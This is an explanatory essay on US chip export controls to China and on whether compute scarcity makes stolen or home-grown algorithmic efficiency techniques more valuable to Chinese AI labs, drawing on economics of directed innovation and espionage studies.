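# Chip export controls and the value of algorithmic efficiency to compute-constrained Chinese AI labs

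## What the chip controls restrict and what algorithmic efficiency is

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the chips used to train and run advanced artificial intelligence (AI). These chips supply compute, or processing power, which labs measure in chips or in FLOP (individual arithmetic operations). What a lab can build depends on both its compute and its algorithmic efficiency, which is how much model performance it gets from a given amount of compute. The US rules limit labs' compute but do little to limit their algorithmic efficiency.

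Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese lab DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the bans on advanced chips were his company's problem and that money never had been (AI Frontiers, *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI*, 2025). Such a lab is compute-constrained, meaning it would use more chips than it can obtain at any ordinary price. Better methods could make up for some of the missing hardware. The lab may find these methods in published research, develop them itself or steal them from a US competitor, and the scarcity that the controls create could make both developing and stealing them more attractive.

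### The export rules since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export rules for the US Commerce Department, released the first of these controls on October 7, 2022. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments to BIS on October 2022 IFR* (2023) describes them as limiting the development and production of specific types of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment in China. According to AI Frontiers, the US government wanted to keep both chipmaking tools and AI chips from China. At the time, the AI chips came mostly from US firms such as Nvidia. The rules identified controlled chips partly by interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. A manufacturer could therefore keep selling to China by slowing the interconnect without slowing the chip's arithmetic.

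A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) changed the test. BIS now looked at performance density, roughly a chip's processing performance for its size, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains. Some chips below the new threshold fell into a "gray zone" in which exporters had to notify BIS before shipping. BIS also extended the licence requirements to 43 countries to stop firms from passing chips on to China through third parties. From November 17, 2023, exporters needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips were going.

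The Bureau of Industry and Security published the next revision, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*, on December 5, 2024. It widened US jurisdiction over goods that foreign factories make with US technology, adjusted the limits on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and added firms to the Entity List, a list of companies that exporters need a licence to ship to.

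The controls left two large openings. Chinese companies could legally buy weaker chips that Nvidia designed for their market, and China reportedly imported about a million of these in 2024. They could also use chips they were barred from buying by renting time on them remotely in somebody else's data centre. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast discussion from January 2025, the analyst Dylan Patel named ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies.

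The later rules measure chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of 15,832 and the newer B200 about 36,000, according to the figures in the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

With the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, BIS tried to close the third-country routes by requiring export licences worldwide. Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes three groups of countries. Eighteen allies could import without limit. For China and the other countries under a US arms embargo, BIS would deny licence applications by default. Each remaining country received a default allocation of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s. The rule also created a control on model weights, the numbers that make up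 a trained model. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) explains that this control covered models with private weights that were trained using 10<sup>26</sup> or more operations. A companion rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), targeted the foundries that manufacture chips to other companies' designs.

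Exporters had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the Diffusion Rule. That month, after protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The older controls on China stayed, but BIS put nothing in place of the worldwide system for the next year and a half, so Chinese firms could keep renting chips in countries such as Malaysia.

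The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then loosened the direct route in January 2026. BIS had until then reviewed applications to ship advanced chips to China under a presumption of denial. For chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, it now judges each application separately. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X fall under both limits, while the B200 is too fast. The conditions are heavy:

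- Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume that goes to customers in the United States.
- Exports may not delay any US customer's order or divert foundry capacity from US users.
- An independent laboratory in the United States has to test samples of the chips.
- The buyer has to screen anyone who will use the chips remotely.

This gave exporters a chance of a licence but no right to one. The presumption of denial still applied to Chinese companies' sites outside China, so a Chinese firm applying for H200s had better prospects for a site in China than for a subsidiary in Malaysia.

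That overseas case had become uncertain because the Diffusion Rule had moved the 2023 control on Chinese companies abroad into a different section of the regulations, and exporters asked whether the control had lapsed with the rest of the rule. On May 31, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the control had not lapsed, and that data centres could keep using the chips they already held. The guidance did not address rental.

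The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the controls to rented computing power in November 2026. Its stated aim, in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is to stop companies from getting round the existing limits through data centres in third countries. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's current term for AI.) Under the rule, in force since November 19, a supplier needs a licence to send controlled chips to any foreign data centre that it knows will give companies based in China or the other embargoed countries access to a total of more than 12 million TPP. The National Law Review converts that to 758 H100s, or five of Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 racks. Linked data centres count as one. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), the rule also covers intermediaries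 that train models for a Chinese company or supply it with models. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates now need licences too, with some exceptions, and that BIS has formally repealed the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights.

Data centres that already provide a "significant volume" of compute to Chinese companies must hold a licence, not just have applied for one, by February 17, 2027 to continue. BIS has not defined "significant volume", according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Lin (2026) reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that BIS issued further guidance on December 1 and will review requests case by case. Lin also relays early reports of delayed Chinese releases.

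The new rule leaves Chinese companies some access to compute. It doesn't cover chips inside the United States, because they haven't been exported, so it doesn't stop a Chinese company from renting them there. Smaller rentals fall below the rule's threshold. Compute that serves only commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products or videos for users, is exempt if the operator files a report.

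BIS now maintains that its 2023 control always covered a data centre that gave more than half of its compute to a Chinese company, but WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) cites the bureau's earlier advice that providing computing capacity was a service outside the regulations. Whichever reading is legally correct, Chinese companies rented advanced chips abroad in those years, so the scarcity was real but partial. Any claim about how scarcity affected Chinese labs has to account for these rentals.

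### What a lab spends its compute on

A lab uses compute for experiments, for the final training of its models and for serving users. Researchers experiment by training small models to test a new design or a new mix of data, then drop most of the ideas and test the rest in larger models. These experiments can take a lot of compute. In 2022 researchers corrected a mistake in how labs divided compute between the size of a model and the amount of training data, a correction named after the Chinchilla model. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical essay from February 2026 on large language models, suggests that the mistake went uncorrected for years partly because exposing it took a series of very large training runs.

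Final training has two stages. Pretraining builds a model's basic abilities and takes a great deal of compute in one long run. Post-training refines its performance on particular tasks. Once the model is public, every answer it gives a user also uses compute. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, it had to restrict outside developers' access. AI Frontiers presumes this was because DeepSeek didn't have enough chips to meet demand.

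Training, experiments and serving users can all draw on the same stock of chips. A method that halves the compute needed to serve users frees chips for experiments, and a lab with a fixed stock has to cut back on other work to do one more large training run. A shortage may therefore affect a lab's other work before it affects the quality of its best model.

### Effective compute and the pace of progress

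Researchers measure an efficiency technique by the compute it saves. If a technique lets a lab reach the same performance with half the compute, it has a compute-equivalent gain of 2. A lab's effective compute is its physical compute multiplied by this gain. An essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, explains this definition in detail.

Suppose that a US lab trains with 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and a Chinese lab with 10<sup>25</sup>, and that the US lab discovers a technique that doubles its effective compute to 8 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Its lead grows from fourfold to eightfold. If the Chinese lab obtains the technique, its effective compute also doubles and the lead returns to fourfold. To reduce the lead below fourfold, the Chinese lab needs something that the US lab lacks. The example assumes that the technique helps both labs equally, but some techniques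 work better at larger scale.

Dario Amodei, the head of the US lab Anthropic, calls such gains "compute multipliers". In a passage that *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes, he writes that every leading company regularly finds them, with many of about 1.2x, some of about 2x and very occasionally one of about 10x.

How quickly they add up is much less certain. The Epoch AI essay collects estimates ranging from about 1.1 times to 300 times a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) provides one of the more careful estimates, based on experiments comparing an older type of network with the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The essay also compares two OpenAI models, GPT-3 and the much later gpt-oss-20b, which took about the same compute to train.

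| Estimate | Gain per year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI essay, best guess | About 10× (80% interval 2× to 50×) | All training compute, post-training included |
| Amodei, 2025 | About 4× | Ideas of every size, including better use of hardware |
| GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b | 2× to 5× | Performance of OpenAI models on one benchmark |
| Epoch AI, earlier estimate | About 2.8× (compute needed halves every 8 months) | Training compute for a fixed level of performance |
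| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.23× | Model design and training method at 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, without data or post-training |
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | About 1.3× | The core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer itself |

Much of the spread between estimates comes from counting different things. The Epoch AI essay attributes a large part of recent progress to better training data, which the lowest estimates leave out. It also acknowledges that its evidence is weak, because few models have known training compute, benchmarks go out of date, and the usual statistics assume that all labs have equally good methods at any one time. Parker Whitfill has argued that this last assumption could make one such estimate of the growth rate as much as nine times too high. The sceptical essay suspects that Amodei's figure counts some progress twice. When a lab buys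 more chips, it may use a smaller share of their capacity until engineers restore it, and the double counting occurs if that repair is treated as an efficiency gain while the new chips are also counted in full. The essay's author admits to having no experience of training language models, so the 1.3 figure is more useful as a warning about definitions than as a measurement.

How much a lab could gain by stealing a rival's methods depends heavily on the estimate of yearly progress in algorithmic efficiency. Suppose a lab has a quarter of its rival's compute and its methods are one year out of date. If efficiency improves 10× a year, the lab is 40 times behind in effective compute, and copying the missing year's methods would reduce the gap to four times. If efficiency improves 1.3× a year, the lab is about five times behind, and copying would barely help. Even the tenfold gain is an upper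 limit, because much of any year's progress appears in public papers.

### Techniques, secrets, weights and outputs

Public debate often conflates several things that a Chinese lab might get from a US one. Published techniques are the most openly available of these. One example is "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the network processes each piece of text. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates its efficiency gain at a factor of 2, or perhaps 3 in DeepSeek's highly tuned version. Anyone can read the papers and use the method, but making it work well takes skill and experiments.

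An algorithmic secret is a method, result or recipe that a lab has not published and that raises its efficiency or gives it a new capability. It may be a design, a way of preparing data or the knowledge that a promising idea fails. An employee can carry some secrets in memory, but others are hard to use elsewhere because engineers have fitted them to a particular set of chips and training setup.

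A lab that copied a finished model's weights would have the model without having to train it, but would still need chips to serve it to users. It also wouldn't learn from the weights how to train the next model. The Diffusion Rule's control on weights did not cover training methods. Since its repeal, the export rules described above have covered chips, chipmaking and related technology, but not labs' training methods.

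Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, the answers it gives to users. This requires only access to the stronger model, not a break-in, and can save a lot of compute. DistilBERT, an early and small example that the Epoch AI essay cites, kept 97% of its parent model's abilities with 3% of the training compute. A lab that uses distillation will seem very efficient in its own training compute even if it has discovered nothing. The Chinese lab Moonshot has faced this suspicion about its Kimi K3 model. Lin reports that Moonshot credits the gains to changes in the model's design and denies that they came from distillation.

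### Two hypotheses about scarcity

The first hypothesis is that chip scarcity raises the value of theft. When tight controls prevent a lab from buying more chips, another chip may be worth far more to it than the market price. Economists call this value the shadow price. A stolen technique that doubles effective compute partly substitutes for the chips the lab cannot get, so the lab should be willing to risk more for it as controls tighten.

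The second hypothesis is that the same shortage of compute gives Chinese researchers more reason to look for ways of saving it, so they may find methods that better-supplied US labs had less need to look for. Economists call this induced innovation. If the hypothesis is right, part of the controls' effect would wear off as the labs adapted, and no amount of security at US labs would prevent that.

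A shortage of chips can encourage both theft and invention, and one lab may do both at once. The higher a lab's shadow price of compute, the more it gains from any method that saves compute, whether it stole the method or devised it. Invention can reduce the incentive to steal, because a lab gains nothing by stealing a technique it has already found. But a lab short of chips also has fewer for the experiments that invention requires, which may push it back towards theft.

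## What a stolen efficiency technique is worth to a lab short of chips

In Situational Awareness, a 2024 series of essays, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner guessed that US export controls perhaps triple the cost of compute for Chinese labs and cost American investors hundreds of billions of dollars. He complained that US labs were meanwhile leaking algorithmic secrets worth as much as tripling a lab's compute. He expected these secrets to become far more valuable, and thought that if US labs could protect them, their better methods might be worth 10 to 100 times as much compute.

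Aschenbrenner compared how much export controls hurt Chinese labs with how much leaks help those labs. He did not claim that the controls make the leaks more valuable. Whether they do depends on what a lab wants to use its compute for.

### Aschenbrenner's premises

The 10x to 100x figure depends on how fast methods improve. In the opening essay of the series, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves by half an order of magnitude a year, or slightly more than threefold. At that pace, two years of progress are worth a tenfold increase in compute, and four years are worth a hundredfold increase. Published estimates range from about 1.3x to about 10x a year.

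Aschenbrenner also expected US labs to be years ahead in their methods, but the evidence for that is weaker. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from a company that competes with Chinese labs and wants tighter controls, puts the best US models at least several months ahead. At Aschenbrenner's pace, a six-month lead in methods would be worth about 1.8 times as much compute. But a lead in models is not the same as a lead in methods, and his forecast applied only if the labs kept their secrets. A short lead doesn't show whether those secrets leaked, because Chinese labs could also have found good methods themselves.

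Aschenbrenner was right that US labs would publish less. OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023 (Pilz, Heim and Brown, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, 2023). But withholding the details has protected the labs less than he expected, partly because knowing that something can be done helps rivals do it. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other labs followed within months, some using several times less training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

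Reasoning models are also relevant to another of Aschenbrenner's premises, the "data wall". He thought labs would run out of useful internet text, that bigger models alone would then stop helping, and that whoever found a way past it would hold the most valuable secret of all. He named reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, as a likely solution, and it did become the main new source of progress in 2024. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, in early 2025, so this breakthrough did not leave Chinese labs behind for long.

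The value of theft depends most on the premise that costs rise threefold. That figure resembles Aschenbrenner's estimate, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, that Huawei's Ascend 910B chip gave two to three times less performance per dollar than an equivalent Nvidia chip. If price were the only obstacle, a lab could still buy all the compute it was willing to pay for. But Aschenbrenner acknowledged that nobody knew how many such chips China could make, and quantity has since become the greater problem. Anthropic cites an analysis of the two companies' plans that projects Huawei will produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The chips that Chinese labs could buy legally varied a good deal. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) puts the computing performance of the H20, which Nvidia designed for China, at 6.7 times lower than the H100's.

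Chinese labs have therefore faced a higher price for some compute and a limit on how much they could get at any price. A stolen technique is worth a different amount under each constraint.

### When the controls raise the price

The figures in this section are illustrative. Suppose a training run costs $100 million and a stolen technique cuts the compute it needs to a third. The lab reaches the same performance for $33 million and saves $67 million. If export controls triple the price of compute, the run costs $300 million without the technique and $100 million with it, so the theft saves $200 million, three times as much as before. This is the simplest argument that scarcity raises the value of theft, and it is correct for a lab set on reaching a fixed performance target.

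A lab that places less value on the finished model may gain less from the technique after the controls raise prices. If the model is worth $150 million to the lab, then before the controls the lab would train it either way, and the technique saves $67 million. After the controls, the run costs $300 million without the technique, so the lab wouldn't train the model. With the technique, the run costs $100 million, which leaves the lab $50 million ahead. Higher prices raise the value of the stolen technique only if the model is worth more than about $167 million to the lab.

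Aschenbrenner's comparison best fits a lab with a fixed budget. When the price of compute triples, the lab can buy a third as much, and a stolen technique that triples efficiency brings its effective compute back to where it was. The US lab also has the technique, so it keeps the advantage the controls give it. If the two labs spend equal sums, the controls give the US lab a threefold advantage and the secret gives it another threefold, so it leads by 9 to 1 before the theft. Afterward it leads by 3 to 1 because the controls still work. Its lead would also be 3 to 1 if it had kept the secret and the government had dropped the controls, so in this example a leak shrinks the lead as much as dropping the controls would.

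The pattern is the same when the difference in compute is larger. If a US lab has 10 units of compute and a threefold technique, and a Chinese lab has 1 unit and no technique, the US lab leads by 30 to 1 in effective compute. If the Chinese lab steals the technique, the lead falls to 10 to 1. A tenfold gap is realistic, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI together, according to Epoch AI. Stealing a technique that works better at larger scale, such as the Transformer, would close less of the gap.

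### When the number of chips is fixed

A lab that can't buy more chips uses all the chips it has, with or without the technique. The technique lets it do more with those chips rather than spend less on them. How much that is worth depends on how the value of the lab's work, *V*, grows with its effective compute, *E*. A technique that triples efficiency is worth the difference between *V* at 3*E* and *V* at *E*.

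If *V* is the logarithm of *E*, the difference is ln 3, or about 1.10, whatever *E* is, so the lab with 1 unit and the lab with 10 gain the same amount. If *V* is the square root of *E*, value keeps rising strongly with compute, so the larger lab gains more. If *V* is −1/*E*, value rises quickly at first, then levels off toward a ceiling, so the smaller lab gains more.

| How value grows with effective compute | Gain with 1 unit | Gain with 10 units | Effect of scarcity on the gain |
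|---|---|---|---|
| log *E* | 1.10 | 1.10 | None |
| √*E* | 0.73 | 2.3 | Lowers it |
| −1/*E* | 0.67 | 0.067 | Raises it |

The units of value are arbitrary, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. Scarcity raises the value of a technique when returns to compute diminish faster than logarithmically, meaning that *E* times the slope of *V* falls as *E* grows.

Each extra unit of compute is worth more to a lab short of chips, but an efficiency technique gives that lab fewer extra units because the technique acts on the chips the lab already has. In the logarithmic case, these two effects cancel out. An extra unit is worth about ten times as much to a lab with 1 unit as to a lab with 10, but a 1% efficiency gain is equivalent to an extra hundredth of a unit for the smaller lab and an extra tenth for the larger one.

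The rule changes when theft saves a fixed amount of compute, such as the amount needed to run the experiments behind a discovery. That amount is the same for both labs, so the lab with the higher shadow price of compute always gains more.

The same calculation shows whether a stolen technique makes a lab want more chips or fewer. With the square root, a threefold improvement raises the value of one more chip by about 70%, because each chip now does more and the extra work is still useful. With −1/*E*, the same improvement cuts the value of one more chip to a third. Anthropic argues that algorithmic improvements multiply compute and don't substitute for it, but an improvement can do both. A lab that has got most of what it wants from a threefold improvement has less use for more hardware.

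Some evidence suggests that model performance grows with the logarithm of effective compute. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates that each tenfold increase in effective compute improves a model by about one human standard deviation, the typical spread between people who take the same test. The estimate is based on comparing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 on exams, and later OpenAI models roughly fit it in competitive programming and mathematics. A technique that triples effective compute would then improve a model by about half a standard deviation, whatever the size of the lab. The error bars are wide, and performance gains don't directly measure value. A small improvement may make no difference to a model's users, or it may be enough to make the model useful.

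Scarcity can also raise the value of a stolen technique when a capability requires a threshold amount of compute and the technique would get the lab there. It lowers the value if the lab is left too far below the threshold. Suppose a capability requires 12 units of effective compute. A lab with 5 units can't reach it, but a technique that triples effective compute would give the lab 15. A lab with 20 units can reach the capability without the technique, and a lab with 1 unit would fall short even with it. Tighter controls that cut a lab from 20 units to 5 would therefore make the technique far more valuable to it, but if they cut the lab to 1 unit, the technique would lose most of that value.

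### Catching up, leading and serving users

A lab that wants to match an existing US model gains little from exceeding it, so the returns to compute fall quickly once the lab reaches that target. This is the aim for which a chip shortage most plausibly raises the value of a stolen technique, provided that the technique brings the target within reach.

A stolen efficiency technique saves time for a lab that would eventually reach its target anyway. If the lab's effective compute grows ninefold a year, a technique that triples efficiency brings the target six months closer. If tighter controls slow that growth to threefold a year, the same technique saves a full year. The time saved doesn't depend on how many chips the lab starts with, as long as the target requires more than three times its current effective compute. So a lab whose compute has stopped growing may want a stolen technique more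 than a small lab whose compute is still growing. The calculation fails if the lab would have found the technique itself before reaching the target, because the theft would then save only the work of finding it.

To lead, a lab has to pass a rival that already has the technique. A Chinese lab with 1 unit of compute remains ten times behind the US lab after the theft, so it has gained almost nothing toward leading. A Chinese lab with 12 units would trail by 30 to 12 without the technique but lead by 36 to 30 with it. A theft of this kind is therefore worth more to a lab with plenty of chips than to one that is short of them.

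Aschenbrenner's scenario for a Chinese victory combines stolen algorithms with abundant compute. He wrote in *The Free World Must Prevail* that China's path was to "outbuild the US and steal the algorithms". He thought electric power would limit the largest training clusters more than chips would, and that China could supply it, having built about as much new generating capacity in a decade as the United States had in total. Theft becomes decisive in that scenario because export controls have failed to keep China short of compute, so the scenario doesn't support the idea that scarcity makes theft more valuable.

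The victim's loss can also differ from the thief's gain. Aschenbrenner argued that a lead of one or two years, but not one or two months, would give US labs time to make very powerful systems safe. If he is right, a theft that shortens the lead could do the United States great harm even if the Chinese lab remains in second place.

When demand is limited, a technique for serving more users with the same compute is worth more to a lab that is short of chips. Suppose one unit of compute serves a million users, and a technique triples that number. If each lab has more would-be users than it can serve, a lab with 1 unit gains 2 million users and a lab with 10 units gains 20 million. But if each lab has only 3 million would-be users, the smaller lab still gains 2 million, while the larger one already serves everyone and only frees 2 units of compute, which it, unlike the smaller lab, could have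 bought at the market price.

DeepSeek's trouble in meeting demand for R1 suggests that at least one Chinese lab has been in the smaller lab's position. Only some techniques would have helped it, because a better way to train a model doesn't necessarily reduce the computing power needed to run it. The controls also affected training and serving users unevenly. The H20 chip was weak at arithmetic but had fast memory, which made it useful for serving users, as RAND complained when it asked the US government to restrict the chip. While Chinese labs could buy the H20, a stolen training method may have eased a more severe shortage than a stolen method for serving users would have.

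### Who gains when a technique spreads

Pilz and colleagues explain why cheaper AI helps followers match old models without necessarily helping them catch up with the leader. In their account, a model's performance depends on how much its developer spends on training compute, and better chips and algorithms change that relationship in two ways. A given level of performance costs less, which they call the access effect, and a given amount of spending buys better performance, which they call the performance effect. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test, for example, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A developer who still spent $1,000 in 2021 could train a better classifier than before.

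In Pilz and colleagues' basic model, every developer gets each efficiency improvement at the same time. The largest spender reaches a new capability first, a middling company reaches it later, and eventually an individual can afford it. By then the largest spender has more advanced capabilities. Pilz and colleagues then drop the assumption of equal access, because leading labs hire many of the best researchers and keep their discoveries secret. A follower that steals a technique regains equal access to it. The follower can then reach a given capability with less compute and get more capability from the compute it has, while the leader, which already had the technique, gains nothing new.

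Because of the access effect, a stolen technique is worth something even to a lab that has no hope of leading. A model needs a certain level of performance to find weaknesses in software, and a model that reaches that level can find them even if a US lab has a tenfold advantage. But a lack of chips can still keep the lab from reaching that level.

A ceiling on useful performance also helps the follower. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and more compute hardly improves them. Where such a ceiling exists, the leader gains little from each new technique and the follower keeps closing the gap. Pilz and colleagues expect the opposite in direct competition, such as financial trading or a court case, where being slightly better than an opponent can win nearly everything. A performance ceiling resembles the −1/*E* case, in which a small lab gains most.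 In direct competition, a lab still behind after a theft may gain very little.

Epoch AI tests any technique that might help a lab with less compute by asking whether it helps that lab more than it helps the leader. If both gain equally, a tenfold gap in compute stays tenfold. RAND made a similar argument about DeepSeek, noting that US companies with hundreds of thousands of advanced chips could use DeepSeek's discoveries to train stronger models of their own.

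Stealing an efficiency technique from a US lab immediately narrows the gap in effective compute, because the US lab already has the technique and only the thief's effective compute rises. But even if the thief copied all of the US lab's secrets, it would still be behind by the full difference in physical compute.

Epoch AI doubts that copying, whether through theft, gossip, hiring or reconstruction from public hints, makes up for a tenfold gap, even when it works well. A lab that learns a new method might still need three months to train a model with it. If methods improve at Aschenbrenner's pace, the leader's efficiency rises by about a third in that time, so a 10 to 1 lead becomes roughly 13 to 1 before the copied method has produced a model. MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so whatever they learn from others hasn't removed their need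 for experiments. Ideas also spread in both directions, through published papers and researchers who change jobs.

Stolen code could spare a lab some of the trial and error of reconstructing a method from rumours, but the lab would still have to do the final training run. Epoch AI calls its own evidence limited, but the conclusion that copying falls well short of closing a tenfold compute gap follows mainly from the size of the gap. The same techniques could matter a great deal against a rival with only twice the compute.

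### What a thief can use

A stolen technique may deliver less than the threefold gain assumed so far, because labs develop their methods on particular hardware. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, and Pilz and colleagues expect that leading labs may increasingly fit their models to such hardware. They also cite research in which specialised hardware, such as chips that calculate with less precise numbers, improved computing power per dollar by as much as tenfold. A lab that steals a training recipe relying on those number formats won't get the gain if its chips don't support them.

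The mismatch would be worst for a lab that moved to Chinese chips. RAND says DeepSeek used Nvidia hardware for its V3 model because Chinese chips were in shorter supply, were lower in quality and had weaker software. A lab with Nvidia chips can adapt much of the code another Nvidia user has written, but a lab that switched to Huawei's chips would have to rewrite the low-level code, and the new version might run slowly. Controls that push Chinese labs towards domestic hardware may therefore make some US secrets less useful to them. General findings, such as which kinds of training data help or which promising ideas fail, would keep more of their value.

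The thief also needs people who understand the technique. *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal's study of how companies learn, defines the term as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, assimilate it and put it to commercial use. This ability depends largely on what the firm already knows, and firms that do their own research are better at using the research of others. Chinese AI labs should have high absorptive capacity. Even Anthropic, which has reason to stress their dependence on US technology, describes their talent as world-class.

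A severe chip shortage could still reduce a lab's ability to use stolen techniques while giving it more reason to want them. If labs learn by running experiments, a lab with too few chips will be slower to judge whether a stolen method works and slower to fix it when it fails. Cohen and Levinthal wrote about firms in general and didn't study computing power, so this extends their argument.

The best measurements of what theft is worth come from the Cold War. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) uses East German intelligence archives to compare the flow of informants' reports from the West about each industry between 1970 and 1989 with that industry's productivity (how much it produced from its labour and capital). Glitz and Meyersson found that espionage significantly narrowed the productivity gap with West Germany, and they estimate that without it the ratio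 of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War.

Two of their findings bear on AI. Relatively few high-quality pieces of information produced most of the benefit, which suggests that the value of the average leak is a poor guide to the value of the best one. The benefit was also greatest in industries closest to the West German technological frontier. *The benefits of industrial espionage*, a BSE Focus summary of an earlier version of the study, describes these as industries in which East Germany was not too far behind. The Soviet Union did worse. It often struggled to use what its spies brought home, and many of its acquisitions led to technical dead ends, according to The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth?* (2017).

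The East German history is better evidence for Cohen and Levinthal's view, that know-how helps a thief, than for the idea that the neediest thief gains the most. It is a limited guide to Chinese AI, because an industry far from the frontier usually lacks both skills and equipment, while the leading Chinese labs have the skills but lack the chips. We therefore can't use it to estimate how much a highly skilled thief loses by having too few machines.

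## Whether scarcity makes labs invent more efficient methods

A lab with skilled researchers and too few chips can look for its own ways of saving compute instead of stealing them. Critics of the controls argue that the shortage makes Chinese labs try harder to find them. Economists have debated the same idea about scarce labour since the 1930s. They have found that scarcity can encourage or discourage innovation, depending on how the new technology affects the usefulness of the scarce input.

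### Hicks and the price of a scarce input

In *The Theory of Wages* (1932), John Hicks argued that a change in the relative prices of inputs is "itself a spur to invention", especially invention that saves whatever has become more expensive. Acemoglu (2010), in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*, quotes Hicks and describes two historical versions of the argument. H. J. Habakkuk claimed that American manufacturers mechanised faster than British ones in the nineteenth century because American workers were scarce. Robert Allen has argued that cotton-spinning machines spread quickly in Britain and slowly in France and India because wages were higher in Britain, so the machines saved more money there.

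An AI lab's main inputs are compute and researchers. The controls make compute scarce for Chinese labs, while their researchers are fairly cheap. Epoch AI puts a junior researcher's pay at $100,000 to $200,000 a year at DeepSeek and around $350,000 at OpenAI and Anthropic. By Hicks's reasoning, Chinese labs should favour methods that take more of their researchers' time and less compute, such as rewriting code by hand so that it runs faster.

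Hicks's argument is about the direction of research, and a lab could focus more on saving compute while making less progress overall. Acemoglu argues that scarce labour might slow innovation because there are fewer workers to use each new machine and firms earn less profit. A lab with fewer chips likewise has less hardware on which to use a new method, and it may earn less from users to pay for research.

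### Which input inventors work on

In Acemoglu's 2002 theory of directed technical change, scarcity of an input has two opposing effects on the value of new designs that use it. *Necessity is the Mother of Invention* (Hanlon, 2014) sets out the model for an industry with two inputs, in which companies design machines to work with one input or the other. The value of a new design for input *i* is proportional to *p<sub>i</sub>*<sup>1/α</sup> × *Z<sub>i</sub>*, where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the price of the goods made with the input, *Z<sub>i</sub>* is the quantity of the input, and α is a constant between 0 and 1. When the input becomes scarce, *p<sub>i</sub>* rises, which makes a design more valuable (the price effect). But *Z<sub>i</sub>* falls, which makes the design less valuable because there is less of the input to use it with (the market-size effect).

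The balance depends on how easily users can switch between the two inputs, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above 1, users switch easily, so the price of the scarce input doesn't rise enough to make up for its smaller market, and inventors focus on improving the more abundant input. If it is below 1, the price effect is stronger and inventors try to get more out of the scarce input.

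For a Chinese lab, the theory's prediction depends on what might replace the missing Nvidia chips. Researchers are a poor substitute for chips, so a shortage should direct effort towards getting more from each chip. Huawei's chips are a much closer substitute, and in their case the effort should go towards making them easier to use. These elasticities of substitution are guesses, but they show why more innovation need not mean better algorithms.

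### When scarcity speeds up progress and when it slows it

In his 2010 paper, Acemoglu proved that scarce labour encourages total technological progress if new technology lowers the marginal product of labour, which is the extra output from one more worker, and discourages it if new technology raises that marginal product. In the Cobb-Douglas formula, which economists often use to describe production, new technology always raises the marginal product of labour, so scarce labour always discourages progress.

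With compute in place of labour, the question is whether a better algorithm makes an extra chip more or less useful to the lab. Acemoglu analysed a case that closely matches effective compute, in which technology multiplies the quantity of one input. In that case, scarcity can encourage progress only if the elasticity of substitution between inputs is below 1 and the scarce input's share of costs is not too large. At an elasticity of 0.5 with constant returns to scale, a lab's compute would have to cost less than its researchers, with each valued at its marginal product.

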